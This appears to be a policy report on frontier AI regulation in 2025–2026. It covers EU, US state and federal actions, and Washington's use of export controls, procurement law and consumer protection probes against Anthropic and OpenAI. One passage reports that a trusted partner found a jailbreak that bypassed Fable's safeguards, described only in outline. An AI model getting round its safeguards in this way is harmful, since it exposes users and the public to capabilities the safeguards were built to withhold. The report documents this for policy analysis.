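Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, mainly concerned high-impact uses of AI, though the government had proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. The bill died in January 2025, when a political crisis led to the prorogation of Parliament, which cancelled all unfinished business. Its death alone is therefore weak evidence about AI policy. The next government's attitude is better evidence, as its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in 2025 that he wanted to avoid putting too much weight on regulation.

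Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024 and meant them to cover the most capable general-purpose models. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead.

All three cases fit Leicht's prediction that countries without a frontier developer will not regulate how others build models, but they are weak evidence for his explanation, which is fear of Washington. None of the three governments imposed a duty that a developer could resist, so the effect of that fear is hard to distinguish from that of a crowded timetable or a loss of interest.

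Some observers also point to the renaming of institutions. CSIS notes that the AI Safety Summit, first held at Bletchley, became the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and then CAISSI in autumn 2026.

These changes reflect fairly well what governments wanted to talk about, but they do not count as retreat in the sense used here, because neither the summits nor the institutes had imposed any duties. Testing also continued after the name change. According to CSIS, CAISI agreed in 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

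### Washington against the states

The plainest case of deregulation among the reversals is President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Within days he signed a new order that, as Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* describes it, directed agencies to prioritize innovation and competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. The new order contained no substitute for the old one's duty to report training runs and test results.

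With the federal duty gone, the states were the only American governments likely to regulate developers, and Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

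That margin overstates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter in the Senate, had been negotiating a shorter version, and when the deal collapsed he voted with nearly every other senator to remove the moratorium. The vote shows that the moratorium lacked a majority in that form, but it is weak evidence of how many senators would accept another form of pre-emption. Still, Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation* reports that Congress also left pre-emption out of a second bill later that year.

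Trump then tried to do it without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, does not cancel any state law, and Mondaq's *March 2026* stresses that it could not do so by itself. It sets federal agencies to work on lawsuits, funding conditions and legal theories that might discourage or displace state laws. Most of that work came late or not at all:

| What the order required | Due | Progress |
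|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Still missing in May |
| A notice denying leftover broadband funds to states with such laws | 11 March | States still waiting for full guidance on the funds on 30 September |
| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March | Draft issued on 1 July, still only proposed in late November |
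| A Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days | Stalled in May |
| Recommendations to Congress for a law overriding state rules | None | Published on 20 March |

The administration finished the two items that required no one outside the White House and the Justice Department. In late April, an FTC spokesman said the commission's statement would come out "very soon", according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). More than two months later, the commission released only a draft for public comment.

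The missing Commerce list mattered most because other steps depended on it. The task force was supposed to get targets from the list. Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365's Impact On AI Regulation* explains that the communications regulator could not start its proceeding until Commerce had named the laws it objected to.

The broadband money, about $21 billion, was potentially the strongest source of leverage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators to expect the rules in June. Arielle Roth, who runs the agency responsible, then told the House that the target was "this summer", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in early September the agency put some of the money into a new bidding round and left other uses to a later update. At the end of that month, states were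 still waiting for the agency to explain how they could use the rest, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

The funding condition may still have had an effect despite the delay, because a threat can work without being carried out. California and Illinois, which both now have frontier laws, were the only two states whose main broadband plans the agency had not approved by the end of June. But Roth gave mapping errors in California and high costs in Illinois as the reasons, and Illinois had not yet enacted its law. Brennen found that states with the most broadband money at risk did not clearly hold back from legislating.

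Federal law forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that this law should prevail when a state makes a developer adjust a model's answers to reduce bias, because the state may be forcing the developer to deceive its customers. Commentators consider this theory untested, according to the *March 2026* article. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the commission that it has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

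Even if courts accepted the theory, it would barely affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because none of them dictates what a developer's model should say. The order also targets laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. This is a greater threat to the three laws, because most of what they require is disclosure.

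So far the Justice Department has challenged other laws. It joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026, and in August it backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Two interventions for one company owned by the president's largest campaign donor are roughly what Bremmer's theory of a fused state and technology elite would predict. The pattern also has an innocent explanation, since the government can only join lawsuits that someone has filed, and xAI filed both.

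New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted a stricter law in July. By late November 2026, no court had struck down a state AI law based on the administration's legal arguments. Democrats will control the House from January, which makes the kind of pre-emption the White House wants less likely.

### Colorado's AI Act

Federal pressure appears to have had the most success in Colorado. The state's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the first general AI law in any state. It required developers of systems for consequential decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required companies using the systems to assess their effects every year (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*).

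Colorado's AI law never took effect. The legislature first moved its start date from February to June 2026. On 9 April xAI sued, arguing among other things that having to retrain or constrain its model Grok to comply would violate the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the law violated equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity. On 14 May, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

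Colorado was already retreating from its AI law, and the lawsuit probably sped that up. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* reports that Polis expressed reservations about the law's effect on innovation on the day he signed it, when Biden was still president. The legislature had also postponed the law once before the lawsuit. When the FTC published its draft statement in July, its main example of a bad state law was still the Colorado Act, which Colorado had replaced seven weeks earlier.

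Texas reached a similar position but drew far less attention, because its legislature narrowed the bill before passing it instead of gutting the law afterward. The first draft, in December 2024, resembled Colorado's AI law, but the version that took effect in January 2026 is not a general AI law.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus is the largest single postponement this report covers. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

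The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start 16 months later than first planned, on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start 12 months later, on 2 August 2028. (Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2026 as the original date for both groups, but the product rules were not due until August 2027.) The Commission had proposed the new dates as outer limits, with an earlier start if technical standards were ready, but legislators made them fixed.

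The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give two official reasons for the delay. The standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. Both claims are credible, but the second is a little awkward because member states themselves had failed to set up these authorities on time, and companies got another 16 months as a result.

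The delay will also have permanent effects. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus spells out that if a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before that date, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A hiring tool launched in mid-2027 can therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely unless it is significantly redesigned. Tools meant for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. Many products will lose this exemption because software changes often, but a longer delay means more products start out with it.

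Other amendments narrowed duties. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. A component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. The AI Act's requirements for machinery will now come through separate machinery legislation.

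For frontier developers, the changes were small and mixed. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 got four more months, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks to generated content. The Commission can no longer approve codes of practice through a formal legal act, but companies can still rely on a code it has assessed as adequate. These changes did not alter the duties in Article 55.

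Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned putting AI systems on the EU market for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers specialised "nudification" apps, and also general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. The recitals list safeguards including data cleaning, refusal training and output filters. A large developer with weak filters could therefore break the law without intending to make such images. The ban is a new binding duty in an amendment that many people describe as deregulation, although it concerns a specific kind of abuse and not catastrophic risk.

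The most important date in the package, 2 August 2026, did not change from the original Act. On that date the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from GPAI developers, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began on time, although legislators could easily have used the late Code of Practice as an excuse to postpone them. The Code was due in May 2025 and came out in July, only three weeks before the duties began. For high-risk systems, missing guidance led to a delay of more than a year. One difference is that the GPAI rules apply to a small number of companies under a single European regulator, while the high-risk rules need 27 countries to set up authorities and thousands of businesses to prepare. Frontier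 developers, at least in their role as developers, were therefore not the companies that gained most from the Omnibus.

### Months from signature to enforcement

If laws arrive too slowly to control AI, there should be a long gap between a law's signing and its first real obligation. For each of four laws, the table below shows the number of months from signing until a frontier developer first had a duty under it, and until an authority could first penalise a breach. For South Korea, the count starts when the government promulgated the act.

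| Law | Signed | First duty on frontier developers | Months | First power to penalise | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 13.7 | 2 August 2026 | 25.7 |
| California S.B. 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3.1 | 1 January 2026 | 3.1 |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 12.4 | 1 January 2027 | 12.4 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 12.0 | 22 January 2026 | 12.0 |

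Some of these figures depend on which dates are used. New York's wait is only 9.2 months if counted from its final text of 27 March 2026. South Korea's ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which in practice extends the last figure for that country to about 24 months. In the EU, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, nearly 38 months after signature. In Illinois, the first duties take effect after just under six months, and those on safety frameworks and audits after almost eighteen.

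By this measure, the EU took about eight times as long as California to give a regulator the power to punish frontier developers. California could move fast because it asked for documents that large developers had mostly published already. The EU had to negotiate a code, and for a year developers had duties under EU law that the Commission could not enforce with fines.

Counting from signature also leaves out the slowest part of the process. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine a GPAI developer, and the first draft was not written with general-purpose models in mind. California's three months become nearly two years if the count starts in February 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 1047, and the resulting law is much weaker than that bill.

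The evidence, mostly from Europe, therefore gives some support to the theory of slow law, though rules on use have fared much worse than duties on developers. The EU's high-risk rules will start 41.6 months after signature if the new date holds, and Colorado replaced its comparable law two years after passing it, before it took effect.

### Deregulation or correction

The record as a whole supports two explanations. The first is that governments wrote ambitious rules while the public was alarmed about ChatGPT, then gave them up when companies complained and competition with China and the United States began to look more urgent. The American evidence for this is strong, because the administration declared a policy of AI "dominance" through minimal regulation in Executive Order 14365. The number of reversals in the same direction also supports this explanation. If governments were only correcting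 drafting mistakes, some of the corrections should have strengthened rules that were too weak.

The other explanation is that the early rules were badly made and governments are repairing them. *The Curious Case* describes governments rushing to regulate AI before they understood it, which produced over-drafted laws that industry objected to and that were then scaled back. The Omnibus fits this account reasonably well, since a conformity assessment is of little use when there is no standard to assess against and no authority to review the result. National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause.

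A government that is correcting a rule, rather than deregulating, should leave behind a version that still serves its purpose. By this standard, revoking Executive Order 14110 was deregulation, as were the moratorium and the main part of Executive Order 14365, because none of them offered an equivalent duty in place of what it removed or threatened. The Omnibus was mostly correction, with some deregulation in the weaker literacy duty and the generous treatment of products already on sale. New York and Colorado fall in between, because both had real objections to their first laws but answered them by removing duties.

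Opponents of regulation have been able to weaken rules that a legislature has passed, but so far they have mostly failed to get rid of them. S.B. 1047, the first RAISE Act, Colorado's Act and the EU's high-risk rules had all passed before they ran into trouble, and in each case a weaker or later rule eventually followed. Biden's order depended on a president's signature, the British and Australian plans on ministers' intentions, and the Canadian bill had not passed. None of the four left a binding duty on frontier developers.

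Standards bodies were aiming to finish most of their work by late 2026, about a year before the EU's high-risk rules are now due to start. The current delay can be explained as a correction, because the standards weren't ready. If the standards are ready by then and the Commission asks for more time anyway, that explanation will no longer hold.

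## Case evidence: how the US government has used its power over AI firms

By early 2026 the Trump administration had revoked the only federal safety duty on frontier developers and was trying to stop the states from imposing their own. It then spent much of the year intervening directly in the affairs of Anthropic and OpenAI. Without a frontier AI statute, officials relied on procurement law, export controls, consumer protection law and plain requests.

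| Case (2026) | Legal basis | Government action | Company response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, March | Two procurement statutes | Excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work | Anthropic sued in two courts | One designation struck down, one upheld; rehearing request pending in mid-November |
| Early access to new models, June | Executive order, voluntary | Asked for up to 30 days' access | OpenAI submitted its Astra model | Framework in use by September but unpublished |
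| Export directive, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act | Barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | Anthropic switched both off for everyone | Lifted on 30 June after Anthropic made commitments |
| GPT-5.6, June | None | Asked OpenAI to limit the release | OpenAI complied but objected | Release to a small group first |
| Consumer protection probe, from summer | Ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic warned of significant costs | No published finding |

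### The reaction to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a preview version had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability can help people defend computer networks or attack them, so officials had reason both to want the model and to worry about who else would get it.

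The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how other parts of the government worked with Anthropic while the Pentagon was officially treating the company as a threat to national security. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use its Mythos model, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News reports cited in the ruling said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to deploy the model.

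In May, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, extended its testing agreements to Google, Microsoft and xAI. It said then that it had already completed about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. CAISI did not say which models.

### The June order and its secret framework

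Officials had also been considering a more formal system. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft of an executive order would have made pre-release vetting mandatory. A later draft asked for 90 days of access to new models. Trump was due to sign an order in late May, with AI executives invited to the ceremony, but he called off the signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) describes the shelved draft as nearly identical to the version Trump signed on 2 June, so the cut from 90 days to 30 may have been the main late change.

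The signed text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified test of a model's hacking ability and decide what result makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The NSA's director decides.
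3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Each step requires the developer's consent. The order's test is also narrower than those in the state laws, because it measures only cyber capabilities. The ability to help someone build a biological weapon, or to escape the developer's control, would not qualify a model.

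Lawyers nevertheless advised developers to take the voluntary process seriously. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or trusted-partner status. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that broad participation could make the framework a de facto standard. This seems plausible for companies that sell to the government, but developers would find it hard to comply with such a standard deliberately, because the criteria are classified and they may not know in advance whether their models meet them.

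The agencies had 60 days to design the framework and finished roughly on time, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House did not publish the framework. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials were already using it to evaluate models, and that neither they nor the companies had to disclose the findings or say who had taken part. OpenAI volunteered that it had submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

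The group Protect Democracy sued for records and received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (Blaze Media, 2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, says that the framework exempts open-source models. If so, it leaves out the models that a government would find hardest to withdraw, since anyone can keep a copy.

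Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, because a published hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. But this is a much stronger reason to withhold the test questions than to withhold the rules of the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government's standards agency publish the criteria, neither of which would require releasing the test questions.

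The lack of criteria also makes favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its say over early access against companies it was in conflict with. The testers' independence is in doubt too. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, said that officials at the Commerce testing centre, by then called CAISSI, had been told to report informally to a White House office.

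### The export directive

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing under its own terms, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for public use, and Mythos has some of those safeguards removed for a limited group of customers.

The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

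A report from Amazon triggered the government's action. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government said that a trusted partner, later identified as Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that gave the model Mythos's abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic had shared the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

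Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic or from someone it showed the report to, and officials may have known more than they disclosed. But the letter gave no specifics, and the company says the government gave its evidence only verbally. Anthropic also says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not protect the company from losing its product three days after release.

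The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so the letter could apply to Anthropic's own staff. Just Security reports that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

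According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the letter was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter targeted mere use of the models. Export controls normally restrict sending chips or designs abroad, but a customer who types a question into Fable never receives the model itself.

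The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers the regulation an odd basis for a ban on all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Germans, and notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Lawfare still considers the framework plausible on its face, and more plausible than the Pentagon's case against the same company. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

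The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement altogether, 18 days after imposing it. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones. Anthropic described the last commitment as closer collaboration on pre-release testing, information sharing and research.

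These commitments overlap with the voluntary measures in the June order. But Anthropic made them while two of its most advanced models were under government control, so they are hard to call voluntary. They are also hard to call binding, because it is unclear whether anyone could enforce them. If Anthropic broke them, the Commerce Department's practical sanction could be to send another letter.

In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. The argument is self-interested, but the problem with the directive is real, because other developers cannot tell from the case how serious a jailbreak has to be before the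 government acts.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, both report the request, and neither mentions a legal basis. OpenAI complied. Mayer Brown (2026) quotes a 26 June announcement by an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI. The developer said it had shown the government its models' capabilities and was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It called this a "short-term step" and expected broader availability in the coming weeks.

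OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, and Altman wrote that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Even so, by September the company was submitting a newer model for review under the finished framework.

OpenAI's compliance illustrates the government's informal power. A company is free to refuse a request, but OpenAI probably found this one harder to refuse than it would have a month earlier, because it had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight.

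The government made a request to OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order. This difference may reflect timing more than favour towards OpenAI. GPT-5.6 was still unreleased, so officials could ask for a delay, while Fable was already in use by hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a contract. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to supply AI to the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing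 law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's 2023 reporting duty, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Of all these cases, the second threat came closest to the government taking control of a developer.

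After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

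Because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In late March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

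| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing beforehand? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
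| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two statutes. Both mention sabotage, but the one before the D.C. Circuit also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority applied this phrase to Anthropic because the company trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive when it appears next to "sabotage". Her reading seems better, because the majority's would make almost any software company that can update its product a potential supply-chain risk.

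The two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on what officials had said and done at the time. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons, and government lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also considered it significant that agencies were eager to work on Mythos with a company the government had cast as a saboteur. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after the company published its views. It concluded that Anthropic's refusal to sign was enough to explain the Pentagon's actions.

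The Pentagon had a stronger case for rejecting Anthropic's terms than for the penalties it imposed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that the military needs certainty from a supplier of critical technology, and that Anthropic was reserving control over lawful military uses. A military customer can reasonably refuse to buy on those terms, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its supplier. She objected to the penalties that went beyond ending the contract, above all the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, for which she found no legal authority.

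Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that reinstating all of the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The surviving designation is narrower. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create legal risk for contractors.

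On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

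In this dispute and the export directive, the government has given developers contradictory signals about safeguards. In March the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for insisting on limits, and in September a court held that training a model to refuse tasks can make its developer a supply-chain risk. In between, the Commerce Department took Fable off the market because its refusals were too easy to get around. A company could satisfy both departments by building one version for the military and another for the public, as Anthropic partly does already, but no published rule requires this.

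### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken the most conventional route, a consumer protection investigation. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

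The commission is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, the same law it wants to use against state AI rules. This law has some advantages over an export letter because it is public, applies to every company and has decades of precedent. It could also make voluntary promises enforceable, because a developer that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. But the law sets no safety standard for frontier models, and a developer that makes few promises gives the commission few grounds for a deception case.

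### Power without general rules

These cases are strong evidence against the simplest version of the technopolar thesis, in which governments no longer matter much to the largest technology companies. One letter made a leading developer withdraw its newest models within hours, and a request with no apparent legal force led a competitor to change its launch. Neither company tried to defy the government, and Anthropic resisted the Pentagon through lawsuits, which depend on the authority of the state's own courts.

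The cases are much weaker evidence that the United States regulates frontier AI. One test is whether a developer could read the rules in advance and know what to do. S.B. 53 passes this test, whatever its weaknesses, because a company can look up the thresholds, deadlines and fines. The export directive fails because the Commerce Department never published a standard for jailbreaks. The June framework also fails, at least for anyone without a security clearance. The procurement statutes are public, but no developer could have guessed from them that usage limits the Pentagon had previously accepted would make it a supply-chain risk.

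Officials had some reason to improvise, because Mythos appeared suddenly, Congress had no law ready, and those who believed a dangerous tool was available to the public had to use whatever powers they had. Such discretion is valuable in an emergency but works badly as a permanent system. Companies learn to stay on good terms with officials, which doesn't necessarily make their models safer. They may also become less willing to share findings about each other's weaknesses if one report can take a product off the market. Critics may keep quiet too, which Lin treated as a harm to the public as well as to Anthropic.

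The treatment of Anthropic and xAI fits Bremmer's later theory of a state fused with favoured technology companies, but OpenAI's fits it less well. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its place there, yet it still faced limits on GPT-5.6 and a subpoena. The pattern also resembles the path to soft nationalisation described in The Cairo Review, but that article appeared after the export directive, so the resemblance doesn't count as a successful prediction.

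This evidence comes from a few cases under one administration in one year, most of them centred on Anthropic. The cases are not independent, because the Pentagon dispute probably affected how both sides behaved in June. The evidence also includes only cases that became public. If a developer quietly changed or delayed a model after a classified review, outsiders would not know, so the government's influence could be considerably greater than it appears.

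The cases also provide little evidence about other democracies. France or Japan could ban an American model at home, but neither could have told Anthropic which of its employees in San Francisco were allowed to use it.

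## Enforcement: what regulators have done with their new powers

The European Commission can also force a frontier model off the EU market, but only under published rules. Its powers over developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models took effect on 2 August 2026. Over the next four months, its AI Office questioned more than 30 companies, and by early December it was reportedly about to open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. No other authority appears to have done as much under a law on frontier AI, but the AI Office had used only its mildest powers.

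### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it had already been holding for a year when its powers began. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these talks a "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how those powers escalate:

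1. **Request for information.** The Commission can demand the documents that the AI Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance.
2. **Model evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these legally binding.
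4. **Market restriction.** In the most serious cases the Commission can have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
5. **Fines.** The Commission can fine a developer, but only after sending its preliminary findings and giving the company a chance to respond.

When officials use the second power, evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them ask for a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, with as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch how they test its model. By contrast, the American order of June 2026 gives officials only the access that a developer agrees to.

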